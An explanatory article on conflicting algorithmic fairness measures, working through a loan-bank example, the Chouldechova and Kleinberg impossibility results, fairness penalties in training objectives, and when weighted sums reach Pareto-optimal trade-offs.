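# Combining conflicting fairness measures in one learning objective: weighted sums, Pareto trade-offs and the choice of weights

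## Which fairness measures conflict, and why?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether models treat people fairly when they help make decisions about them, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Researchers have turned many rival ideas of fairness into formulas. Each formula gives a *fairness measure*, a number for how far a model departs from one definition of fairness, where zero means no departure. A useful model usually cannot score zero on several of these measures at once. Developers who care about more than one often turn each into a penalty and train the model on a weighted sum. Whether that is sensible depends a good deal on the kind of conflict between the measures. Some conflicts follow from arithmetic, so no engineering can remove them. Others depend on how large a gap people will tolerate, and at least one may rest on a disagreement about what caused the differences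 between groups.

### Five measures at one bank

A bank has 1,000 loan applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. These are *protected groups*, meaning they differ in a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which law or policy forbids discrimination. The bank's model gives each applicant a *risk score*, here an estimate between 0 and 1 of the chance that the applicant would repay, and the bank lends to everyone whose score is above a *decision threshold*. In group A 500 applicants would repay and in group B 200 would, so the *base rates*, meaning the share of each group that would repay, are 0.5 and 0.2.

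Among applicants who would default, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share who get a loan. Among those who would repay, the false negative rate (FNR) is the share whom the bank turns away. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of loans that borrowers repay. In the notation used here, Y = 1 means that a person would repay, Ŷ = 1 means that the bank grants a loan, S is the score and G is the group.

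- *Demographic parity*: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). It protects equal access to loans, whatever the repayment records look like.
- *Equalised odds*: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and for y = 1. It protects people with the same true outcome from suffering more mistakes because of their group.
- *Predictive parity*: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B). It protects the meaning of a decision, so that an approval implies the same chance of repayment in both groups.
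- *Calibration within groups*: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and each group g. It protects the meaning of the score, and so removes a lender's reason to read the same score differently for A and for B.
- *Individual fairness*: d(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ≤ L × d(xᵢ, xⱼ), for every pair of people i and j. The gap between two people's predictions may not exceed a constant L times the distance between their relevant features. It protects a person from worse treatment than a similar person gets.

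For the group definitions, the measure is the size of the gap between the two sides. Approval rates of 0.5 and 0.2 give a demographic parity gap of 0.3. American employment practice uses a ratio instead. Under the four-fifths rule, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes it, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact.

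*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) places group fairness measures under three principles. Independence, usually measured by demographic parity, requires that decisions carry no information about a person's group. Separation, measured by equalised odds, requires the same among people with the same true outcome. Sufficiency, which covers calibration and predictive parity, requires that the group add no information about the outcome once the prediction is known.

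### Equal precision against equal errors

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, ties three of these rates together in one line. Take a group of N people. Of these, pN would repay, and the bank lends to a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes (1 − FNR)pN good loans. If a share PPV of all loans is good, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV bad loans for every good one. Divide the bad loans by the (1 − p)N would-be defaulters and the result is

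FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If the bank achieves a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 in group B. The formula does not depend on the model's design, so a better training method with the same PPV and FNR would give the same two false positive rates.

The bank can close that gap, but only by opening another. The table sets the starting rule beside two alternatives.

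| Rule | Group | Loans | Good loans | Approval rate | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rule | A | 500 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| | B | 200 | 160 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Equal errors | A | 500 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| | B | 320 | 160 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Equal approvals | A | 200 | 160 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| | B | 200 | 160 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

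Equalizing error rates leads the bank to make 120 more bad loans in group B, where only about half of approved applicants now repay. Equalizing approval rates, here by lending less to group A, denies loans to 340 people in that group who would have repaid.

A model is *Pareto-optimal* when no other available model is better on one objective and at least as good on all the others. If the bank could choose only among these three rules and cared about all four gaps, each rule would be Pareto-optimal, because each does better than each of the others on at least one gap. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of objective values that the Pareto-optimal models reach. Accuracy has to be among the objectives because a bank that lends to nobody satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds perfectly.

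The formula allows two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, so is the factor p/(1 − p), and the conflict disappears. If prediction is perfect, PPV is 1 and both false positive rates are zero. Chouldechova proved that in all other cases, a yes-or-no rule with predictive parity cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Resampling can equalize the base rates in a dataset. However, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports a warning from Sariola and colleagues (2026), whose resampled hiring data seemed to reach parity on the traditional measures but still showed a disparity of about 10% against data from audit studies.

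*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves the counterpart for scores. Calibration within groups and two kinds of balance cannot all hold, again unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Balance requires that people who would repay have the same average score, y, in both groups, and that people who would default have the same average score, x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal p, the share of its members who would repay, so (1 − p)x + py = p. At the bank, that gives 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 for group A and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 for group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1.

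Both papers responded to a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. A false positive here harms a defendant by wrongly labeling them high-risk. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants from Broward County shows that both claims were correct. Black defendants reoffended at a rate of 51% and white defendants at 39%. At these rates, the formula implies that if PPV and FNR were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual disparity was larger because the false negative rate was also lower for Black defendants.

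### Any two of the three principles

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ between groups, no useful imperfect score satisfies any two of independence, separation and sufficiency. A score that satisfies independence and separation has no predictive signal, one that satisfies separation and sufficiency must predict perfectly, and no score satisfies both independence and sufficiency.

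The equal-approvals rule gives both groups the same approval rate and the same PPV, but it is not a counterexample because it violates sufficiency. Sufficiency also covers the people the bank refuses, and of the 800 refused in each group, 340 would have repaid in A and only 40 in B. Predictive parity is a weaker requirement than sufficiency because it covers only the people approved at one threshold. Some pairs of measures that a developer might put into an objective are therefore compatible even though the principles behind them conflict.

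For yes-or-no decisions, Matsui Smola and Smola also quantify the conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds. The gap in approval rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, where the true positive rate is 1 − FNR, is at least the base-rate gap times the difference between a group's true and false positive rates. The equal-errors rule meets this bound exactly, because its error gaps are zero and its approval gap is 0.18, which equals 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2). Their title result is that no finite list of satisfied criteria certifies that a model is fair, even with equal base rates. If the groups' data differ at all, the groups will differ on some further comparison, however many measures the objective already includes.

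*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) relates two fairness measures to accuracy for scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. For these scores, net miscalibration between groups plus net imbalance in errors equals the model's mean squared error times a fixed number, the difference between a group's share of the positive outcomes and its share of the negative ones. For the bank, that number is 500/700 − 500/1,300, or about 0.33. In the version of the identity for yes-or-no decisions, the total is 0.039 for the starting rule and 0.050 for the equal-errors rule. Equalising the bank's error rates therefore brings the error imbalance to zero but raises the total, because the decisions become less accurate. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments on COMPAS data, raising a penalty on error imbalance likewise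 reduced the imbalance but increased both miscalibration and the total. Opposite gaps cancel in the total, so a small total does not prove that every gap is small.

### Similar people in different groups

Individual fairness also conflicts with demographic parity, for a different reason. The bank's applicants in group B have lower scores on the whole, so a single threshold produces unequal approval rates. To equalise them, the bank needs two thresholds, say 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Two applicants with the same file and a score of 0.5 then get different decisions solely because of their group. Benítez-Peña and colleagues generalise this argument to corrections made after training. If the original predictions depend on the group, any correction that removes the dependence must use the group. It therefore gives different predictions to some pair of people at distance zero, which the definition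 forbids for any constant L. Conversely, strict consistency can carry the disparity in the data into the decisions.

It is less clear how often demographic parity and individual fairness must conflict. Refusing everyone satisfies both, and so does a lottery. To exclude such useless predictors, Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, study the most accurate predictor that satisfies demographic parity, and they give sufficient conditions for it to be individually fair as well. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite them for the claim that, under common conditions, the two notions are compatible only in trivial cases. That reading seems too strong, because the result shows when useful models can satisfy both.

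In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) argues that the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle. Individual fairness depends on a choice of which features make two people similar, and that choice already contains a moral view. Suppose a college concludes that applicants from a disadvantaged group lose 100 points on an admissions test through no fault of their own. It can then treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other, and individual fairness on the adjusted scores favours the same people that demographic parity would. A college that attributes the difference to personal choices can use raw scores, and the matching group measure is equal calibration, which accepts unequal admission rates. For Binns, the conflict is between two beliefs about what caused the disparity, and each belief has a corresponding individual measure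 and group measure.

If unjust circumstances explain the whole difference between A and B, the bank can adjust the scores until the two groups' distributions coincide. One threshold on the adjusted scores then gives equal approval rates and treats similar people alike, so Binns's argument works. It also works if injustice explains none of the difference, in which case the bank uses raw scores and calibration. Binns treats these two explanations as ends of a spectrum but works through only the ends. If the bank thinks injustice explains half the difference, the half-adjusted distributions still differ, and full demographic parity would require different treatment of people who are similar by the bank's own metric. Binns could reasonably answer that such a bank has no reason to want full parity, but somebody must then decide how much of the gap is unjust, and that number plays much the same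 role as a weight between two measures.

Binns also concedes that raw similarity and demographic parity do conflict, because they express opposite beliefs. An institution that answers to people on both sides will face that conflict even if it understands the source. Binns assigns equal false positive rates to one worldview and equal calibration to the other, but the arithmetic behind the COMPAS conflict holds whichever worldview is true. The argument still supports checking, before combining two measures, whether they assume contradictory histories of the same data.

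### How tightly the theorems bind

In practice the gaps don't have to be exactly zero, and the theorems quickly rule out less as the allowed gaps grow. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their result. If all three of their conditions hold to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates are within f(ε) of each other or prediction is within f(ε) of perfect, where f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4). At ε = 0.01, f(ε) is about 0.11, so the bank, with a base-rate gap of 0.3, would need an almost perfect score to meet all three conditions. At ε = 0.05, f(ε) is about 0.32, which is larger than the bank's gap, so the theorem no longer excludes anything there.

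A model that the theorem does not rule out may still not exist. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) first counted, on a grid of possible values, the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that satisfy the formula in both groups while differing between groups by no more than a set tolerance. Over all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 at zero tolerance to 199,314 at a tolerance of 0.1. More combinations qualified at higher PPV, because raising PPV narrows the gap in false positive rates. If the bank's PPV rose to 0.95 in both groups and its FNR stayed at 0.2, its false positive rates would be 0.042 and 0.011, a gap of three percentage points instead of fifteen.

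They then took five real datasets with 16 prediction tasks and tested whether some selection of *k* people would keep all three gaps within tolerance without lowering precision, which they capped at 70%. Of the 16 pairings of task and protected attribute in their main table, eight had a solution for every *k* they tried, six for some, and two for none. Whether a solution existed did not depend only on the size of the base-rate gap. A Ukrainian language exam with base rates of 4% for girls and 11% for boys had no solution, while a diabetes task with rates of 90% and 45% had one if the selection was small.

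The search used the true outcomes, so it shows that a qualifying selection exists, but not that any training method would find it. The result also depends on the choice of absolute tolerances. When a bank lends to very few people, both false positive rates are close to zero, and so is the gap between them. With an FNR of 0.9 and a PPV of 0.8, the rates at the example bank would be 0.025 and 0.006. The ratio is still four to one, because when PPV and FNR are equal across groups, it depends only on the groups' p/(1 − p) terms. Under a ratio standard in the style of the four-fifths rule, lending to fewer people would not reduce the disparity.

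Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) support the findings of Bell and colleagues' search. Their paper, *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjusts a trained model's outputs by integer programming and reports improvements in demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together, with small violations allowed and little loss of performance. Calibration and equal error rates can also be combined exactly if they apply to different things. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) summarises work by Reich and Vijaykumar, who require calibration of the scores but equal error rates only of the decisions based on them, and give conditions under which both hold. This is consistent with Chouldechova's result because such decisions do not satisfy predictive parity, just as decisions under the bank's equal-errors rule do not.

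### How researchers manage the trade-offs

The review by Benítez-Peña and colleagues covers 16 works, nearly all of them methods, that treat group and individual fairness together. It classifies them by stage of intervention and by mechanism. A method can intervene on the data before training, on the objective during training, or on the outputs after training, and about 60% of the works intervene during training. The mechanisms fall into three groups. Some methods change the data or its representation by transforming records, reweighting them, learning new features, or adding counterfactual copies of people with the protected attribute switched. Others change the objective through penalties, similarity metrics, or an adversary trained to predict the group from the model's outputs. The rest adjust decisions afterwards, using group-specific thresholds or corrections to borderline cases.

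Penalties in the training objective are the most common mechanism, used in nine of the works. Most testing relies on just three standard datasets (Adult, COMPAS and German Credit), and only 56% of the methods have public code. Many methods let the user set the weight of each kind of fairness, but Benítez-Peña and colleagues found limited guidance on how to choose these weights or reconcile them with legal and social requirements.

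## How do several fairness measures become one training objective?

Training a model means searching for the parameters that make one number as small as possible. That number is normally the *prediction loss*, L(θ), which grows as the model's predictions move away from the recorded outcomes. Here θ stands for all the parameters that training can change. To make fairness count as well, a developer adds one penalty for each fairness measure:

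L(θ) + λ₁F₁(θ) + λ₂F₂(θ) + … + λₖFₖ(θ).

Each F is a *fairness regulariser*, a fairness measure used as a penalty in the training loss. Each λ is a non-negative weight that sets how much of a rise in prediction loss a fall in the corresponding F can offset. With λ₁ = 0.6, a fall of 0.1 in F₁ offsets a rise of up to 0.06 in the prediction loss. Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a general form for the penalty methods in their review, with two such terms, one for group fairness and one for individual fairness.

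### Two ways to write the weights

Other authors write the objective with *convex weights*, which are non-negative and add up to one:

a₀L(θ) + a₁F₁(θ) + … + aₖFₖ(θ).

Both versions are *weighted sums*, also called linear scalarisations because they turn several objectives into a single number. Dividing the first version by 1 + λ₁ + … + λₖ gives the second. Dividing the second by a₀ gives the first, with λ₁ = a₁/a₀ and so on. Dividing an objective by a positive number doesn't change which model minimises it, so the two versions have the same best model. The conversion back to the first version works only if a₀ is positive. If a₀ is zero, the objective doesn't include accuracy, and no finite λs can reproduce it.

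Take a model with a single parameter, w, which measures how far the bank has moved away from its most accurate model. Suppose the prediction loss is w², the group penalty is (w − 1)² and the individual penalty is (w − 0.4)². Accuracy is then best at w = 0, group fairness at w = 1 and individual fairness at w = 0.4. At the lowest point of the weighted sum the slope is zero:

2a₀w + 2a₁(w − 1) + 2a₂(w − 0.4) = 0.

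Because the weights add up to one, the solution is the weighted mean of the three best values, w = a₀ × 0 + a₁ × 1 + a₂ × 0.4. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give w = 0.38. In the version with λs, the same compromise has a weight of 0.6 on the group penalty and 0.4 on the individual penalty, which again gives w = (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4)/2 = 0.38.

At that point the prediction loss is about 0.144, the group penalty 0.384 and the individual penalty 0.0004. The individual penalty is nearly zero despite having the smallest weight, because 0.4 lies between the other two values. A developer therefore can't tell from the weights how well the trained model will do on each measure.

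### Smooth substitutes for yes-or-no decisions

The three losses in this example have a slope everywhere, which training usually requires. Gradient descent, the standard method, computes the slope of the objective with respect to each parameter and moves the parameter a small step downhill. A demographic parity gap that the bank computes from its decisions has no useful slope. The bank lends to everyone above a threshold, and a tiny change in the parameters usually moves nobody across it, so the gap stays the same until somebody crosses and then jumps.

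Hard decisions can also make the objective non-convex. A *convex* function is shaped like a bowl, so any point that is lowest in its own neighbourhood is lowest overall. *Unleashing Linear Optimizers for Group-Fair Learning and Optimization* (Alabi, Immorlica and Kalai, 2018) describes a lender that minimises its error rate plus the squared difference between women's and men's shares of the approved loans. Even when only rules that never approve a defaulter are allowed, this objective is not convex. It has a local minimum that is not the best solution, where a method that only moves downhill can get stuck.

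Their algorithm gets around the problem by repeatedly using an ordinary learning method to find the classifier with the lowest weighted sum of group error rates. It changes the weights each time, then picks at random among the classifiers it has collected. For a small, fixed number of groups, this comes within any chosen distance ε of the optimum for any objective that varies smoothly enough with the groups' losses, and the number of calls to the learning method grows only polynomially in 1/ε. The guarantee assumes that the learning method solves each weighted problem well, which can't be guaranteed for a neural network.

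Most developers use a simpler method, replacing each decision with the model's score. *FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2024) turns this into a general framework, with code for PyTorch, a widely used library that computes slopes automatically. The framework builds on the fact that many fairness measures compare one ratio across groups. Each ratio has a slope once scores replace decisions.

| Fairness measure | Top of the ratio, within one group | Bottom of the ratio, within the same group |
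|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | sum of all scores | number of people |
| Equal true positive rates | sum of scores of those who would repay | number who would repay |
| Equal false positive rates | sum of scores of those who would default | number who would default |
| Predictive parity | sum of scores of those who would repay | sum of all scores |
| Treatment equality (wrong refusals per wrong approval) | sum of (1 − score) for those who would repay | sum of scores of those who would default |

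For the first three measures, the denominator is a fixed count of people, which the model can't affect. For predictive parity and treatment equality, the denominator changes with the model's scores, which makes these measures harder to optimise.

Buyl and colleagues then offer two kinds of penalty. The simpler kind starts from each group's relative violation, |group's ratio / overall ratio − 1|. At the example bank, approval rates of 0.5 and 0.2 and an overall rate of 0.35 give a violation of about 0.43 for each group. Like the ratio in the four-fifths rule, these violations stay the same if the bank halves both groups' approval rates, so a model can't reduce this penalty by scaling down all its scores. One variant, SmoothMax, is a smooth approximation of the largest violation for any group.

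The other kind, a projection penalty, measures how far the current scores are from the nearest set of scores that satisfies the fairness measure. Each training step first finds those fair scores while holding the model fixed, then moves the model towards them while holding them fixed. Under demographic parity, SmoothMax pushes every score in a group in the same direction by the same amount, while a projection penalty pushes some people's scores harder than others'.

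Buyl and colleagues tested the penalties on four datasets with a small neural network, a range of λs and ten random splits of the data. For demographic parity and equal true positive rates, both penalties reduced the violation with little loss of predictive power, and the projection penalty did better. Predictive parity and treatment equality were much harder to improve. For these measures, SmoothMax never made the violation worse, but the main projection penalty worsened both fairness and predictive power in most cases. Overfitting explains part of the difficulty, since SmoothMax reduced the violations more consistently on the training data than on new data.

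Batch size also affects the fairness penalty. Neural networks usually train on small random batches, which may contain hardly anyone from a minority group. In one test, the average SmoothMax penalty over small batches was too high, and came close to the value for all 39,133 people only at about 1,024 people per batch. Buyl and colleagues used 4,096. They handled several protected attributes at once but penalised only one fairness measure in each run. Their results therefore support the individual terms of a weighted sum but don't test how the terms behave together.

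Equal average scores also don't guarantee equal decisions. Suppose two applicants in group A both score 0.6, and two in group B score 0.9 and 0.3. The average is 0.6 in both groups, so the smooth demographic parity gap is zero. But with a threshold of 0.5, the bank lends to both applicants in A and only one in B, so the gap in approval rates is 0.5.

Buyl and colleagues suggest using a steeper curve. A model typically produces a raw output r, which can be any number, and the function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ) turns it into a score between 0 and 1. If the penalty uses σ(10r) instead, the four scores become about 0.98, 0.98, 1.00 and 0.00, and the smooth gap is 0.48, close to the true one. The steeper curve also weakens the training signal. For the applicant who scored 0.9, the slope of the score falls from 0.09 to about three billionths, so the penalty can hardly change that applicant's score.

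Some systems compare raw outputs instead of scores. One experiment in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) penalizes the squared difference between the groups' average raw outputs, summed over pairs of groups. This penalty reflects the decisions even less closely than a penalty on scores, because raw outputs have no upper limit, so one very confident prediction can offset many modest ones.

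### Berk and colleagues' three penalties

*A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017), by Berk, Heidari and colleagues, presents an early and influential version of the method that makes use of a major advantage of raw outputs. It covers linear regression, which predicts a quantity, and logistic regression, which predicts a probability. In both, the raw output for person i is β·xᵢ, the sum of the person's features xᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient in β.

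Their penalties compare every member of group 1 with every member of group 2. With n₁ and n₂ people in the groups there are n₁n₂ such *cross pairs*. Write gᵢⱼ = β·xᵢ − β·xⱼ for the prediction gap in a pair, and d(yᵢ, yⱼ) for a similarity weight that is larger the closer the two people's actual outcomes are. The individual penalty is

f₁ = (1/n₁n₂) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) gᵢⱼ²,

and the group penalty is

f₂ = [(1/n₁n₂) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) gᵢⱼ]².

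The only difference is that the individual penalty squares the prediction gaps before averaging them, while the group penalty squares their average. Suppose group A has one applicant with an output of 0.6, group B has two with outputs of 0.3 and 0.9, and all three would repay, so every similarity weight is 1. The gaps between A's applicant and the two in B are +0.3 and −0.3. The individual penalty is (0.09 + 0.09)/2 = 0.09. The group penalty is [(0.3 − 0.3)/2]² = 0, because the advantage of A's applicant over one person in B cancels the disadvantage against the other.

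The hybrid penalty, for yes-or-no outcomes, allows some cancellation. It computes a separate squared average for the cross pairs in which both people have the positive outcome and for those in which both have the negative one:

f₃ = [average of d × g over pairs with y = 1]² + [average of d × g over pairs with y = −1]².

The hybrid penalty is also zero in the example above, since everyone would repay. Suppose instead that each group has one person who would repay and one who would default. The gap is +0.3 between the two repayers and −0.3 between the two defaulters. The group penalty is still zero, but the hybrid penalty is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, because favourable treatment of A's repayer no longer offsets harsh treatment of A's defaulter.

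All three penalties are convex in β. A prediction gap equals β·(xᵢ − xⱼ), which is linear in β, and the square of a linear function is convex. The individual penalty is a sum of such squares with non-negative weights, so it is convex too. The group penalty squares an average of these gaps, which is also linear in β, and the hybrid penalty is a sum of two such squares. The standard losses for linear and logistic regression are also convex, so every local minimum of the whole objective is a global minimum, even if a developer adds several of the penalties together. The argument would fail if the penalties compared logistic regression's probabilities, because σ is not linear.

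Berk and colleagues' individual penalty differs from the individual fairness of the bank example. It measures similarity by outcomes instead of features, and it compares people only across groups, so it doesn't penalize unequal treatment of two similar people in the same group. The similarity weight d also affects which kind of fairness the penalties measure. If d is the same for every pair, the group penalty is zero whenever the two groups have equal average predictions, which is a regression version of demographic parity. If d is 1 for equal outcomes and 0 otherwise, the hybrid penalty is zero when the average output for repayers is the same in both groups, and likewise for defaulters. This is close to the balance conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues.

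### Why accuracy has to be in the sum

Like the bank that lends to nobody, a model that gives everyone the same prediction has no gaps, so f₁, f₂ and f₃ are all zero whatever their weights. This useless model therefore minimizes the objective when a₀ = 0, a case the version with λs could not express. The penalties start to compete only when the objective also rewards accuracy, because the model then has to use features that separate people, which opens gaps that the penalties count differently. The bank in the one-parameter example has already ruled out constant models. No value of w makes both of its penalties zero, so they conflict even without the prediction loss.

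Giving all applicants the same score does not remove every fairness penalty. If the bank did this, the smooth version of predictive parity would still show a large gap, because it would be the difference between the two base rates, 0.5 and 0.2.

The three penalties are also small for a model that predicts perfectly, because people with similar outcomes then get similar predictions. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties might therefore seem to be an unusual stand-in for accuracy. They answer that perfect models almost never exist, and that among imperfect models of similar accuracy, the penalties are lower for those that treat similar people in different groups alike.

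### What fairness cost on six datasets

Berk and colleagues trained models on six datasets. For each penalty, they increased λ from zero and plotted prediction error against unfairness, both measured on held-out data, to trace the trade-off curve.

| Dataset | Prediction | Records | Protected attribute | Individual fairness as λ rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above $50,000 | 32,561 | gender | fairly steady cost |
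| Communities and Crime | violent crime rate | 1,994 | race | fairly steady cost |
| COMPAS | violent reoffending | 3,373 | race | almost free, then steep |
| Default | credit card default | 30,000 | gender | almost free, then steep |
| Law School | passing the bar exam | 27,478 | gender | fairly steady cost |
| Sentencing | length of sentence | 5,969 | gender | fairly steady cost |

On every dataset, the models approached the best constant prediction as λ grew. On most, individual fairness reduced accuracy more than group fairness did along the whole curve. The exceptions were COMPAS and Default, where, at low levels of unfairness, a given level of group fairness could reduce accuracy more than the same level of individual fairness.

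Part of the main result follows from the definitions. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so with similarity weights of at most 1, as in these experiments, a model's group penalty is no larger than its individual penalty. A limit of 0.01 on the group penalty is therefore looser than the same limit on the individual penalty, which makes the exceptions more surprising. Berk and colleagues attribute them to overfitting. Models with the group penalty fitted the training data too closely, they say, so cross-validation chose a stronger general penalty on large coefficients, which reduced accuracy somewhat. They also use overfitting to explain the surprising finding that separate models for the two groups barely improved the trade-off on most datasets.

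To compare datasets on one scale, they defined the *price of fairness*. Let β* be the most accurate model without any fairness penalty, and let α be the share of its unfairness that remains acceptable. Then

PoF(α) = (lowest prediction loss among models with f ≤ α × f(β*)) / (prediction loss of β*).

A PoF(0.5) of 1.1 means that halving unfairness raises the error by 10%. PoF is 1 at α = 1 and can only rise as α falls. Berk and colleagues found a mild PoF on COMPAS and Sentencing and a steady rise on Communities and Crime and on Law School. Individual fairness still generally had the higher PoF. On Default, however, PoF rose substantially for group and hybrid fairness and stayed much more stable for individual fairness.

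The price of fairness can be low simply because the best model is barely more accurate than a constant. A constant model satisfies all three penalties, so the price can never exceed the error of the best constant model divided by the error of β*. If the best constant has a mean squared error of 0.25 and the best model has 0.22, perfect fairness can raise the error by at most about 14%. Berk and colleagues note that linear models predict poorly on some of their datasets, so the low prices may partly reflect weak models.

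### Group and individual penalties in recent systems

Berk and colleagues compared group and individual fairness penalties in separate training runs and never combined them in one objective. Recent work has added new terms to the same template, but some of them don't measure what their names suggest.

*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) adds a single weighted penalty to the prediction loss. It links similar people in a network and squares the difference between each person's prediction and the weighted average of their neighbours' predictions. Averaging the neighbours lets some gaps cancel. For example, if the three applicants with outputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 are linked so that the first is a neighbour of each of the other two, the first applicant's neighbours average 0.6 and that applicant adds nothing to the penalty. The other two each add 0.09, so the penalty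 is 0.18/3 = 0.06, compared with 0.09 for Berk and colleagues' individual penalty.

*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) trains on the prediction loss plus two weighted penalties. One covers outcomes, for example equalised odds, and the other grows when the explanation for a prediction depends on group context among people with the same true outcome. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) defines eight measures from three choices: individual or group, merit-based or focused on systemic disadvantage, and all people or only those who truly qualify. Stakeholders assign the weights. The basic individual measure averages the ratios between matched people in different groups, so two pairs with ratios of 1.5 and 0.5 average to 1, which counts as parity.

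FairPricing, a system for setting personal prices, shows how developers choose such weights in practice. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations*, train it on the objective

L_profit + λL_reg − φL_adv.

L_profit is the negative of the average expected profit. L_reg is the gap between the average prices for the two groups, here men and women. L_adv is the error of a second model, the adversary, which predicts a customer's gender from the pricing model's internal representation of that customer. The pricing model is trained to minimise the objective and the adversary to maximise it, so the pricing model learns representations from which gender is hard to predict.

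Individual fairness enters this formula through demand rather than a weight of its own, because customers compare their price with the average price their friends pay. With the settings for one of the two test networks, a customer who pays 5 units more than that average is expected to buy about 76% less, and one who pays 5 units less is expected to buy about 46% more.

Chen and colleagues chose λ and φ by grid search, training with many combinations and keeping the best model whose price gap between men and women was at most 0.5. For one version of the system, this gave λ = 0.1 and φ = 0.01. They tested it on real friendship networks from Pokec, a Slovak social media site, with simulated demand. Adding both group terms cut the price gap from 5.80 to 0.16 and lowered average profit per customer by about 2%, from 11.08 to 10.85. Most of the reduction in the gap came from the simple penalty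 L_reg, which alone brought it down to 0.34, while the adversary alone left it at 3.41. The gap was smallest for λ between about 0.1 and 0.2 and rose slightly beyond that.

The individual results are harder to accept as fair. The same version of FairPricing had an average perceived unfairness of −0.76, which counts as better than the zero that a single price for everyone would give. It achieved this by charging well-connected customers more, so that their many friends felt they had a bargain. The measure lets one customer's good deal offset another's bad one, which Berk and colleagues' individual penalty does not allow. How much individual unfairness matters in this system depends on how strongly customers react to price differences, which Chen and colleagues assume the retailer knows. They set the reaction twice as strong on one network as on the other.

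## Which trade-offs can a weighted sum reach, and which does it miss?

A grid search over weights, like the one Chen and colleagues used for FairPricing, can only find models that minimise the weighted sum for some choice of weights. If every Pareto-optimal model does so, the developer only has to choose the weights well. Otherwise, any search over weights will miss some Pareto-optimal models, and its results will not show that they exist.

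### What positive weights guarantee

If every weight is positive, any model θ* that minimises a₀L + a₁F₁ + … + aₖFₖ is Pareto-optimal. Otherwise, some other model would be better on at least one loss and no worse on the rest, so its weighted sum would be smaller than that of θ*, which contradicts θ* being the minimiser. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the losses, so it holds for neural networks and for hard yes-or-no decisions, as long as training finds the global minimum.

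If some weights are zero, a model that minimises the weighted sum may be only *weakly* Pareto-optimal, which means that no other model is better on every objective at once. Suppose the bank puts all its weight on demographic parity. Lending to nobody then minimises the objective, but so does every other rule with equal approval rates, and some of those are more accurate. This matters when developers sweep a weight over its whole range. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), for example, traces the compromises between a decision maker's loss and fairness by moving a single weight from 0 to 1 inclusive. At 1 the decision maker's loss no longer counts, so if several policies are equally fair, minimising the sum may not select the one with the lowest loss.

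### When every trade-off has its weights

Conversely, every Pareto-optimal model minimises some weighted sum if the losses are convex and the set of allowed parameters is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its members. Tran, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Completed Scalarization Functions*, state the theorem with strictly positive weights. That is slightly too strong, because some models at the ends of the frontier need a weight of zero.

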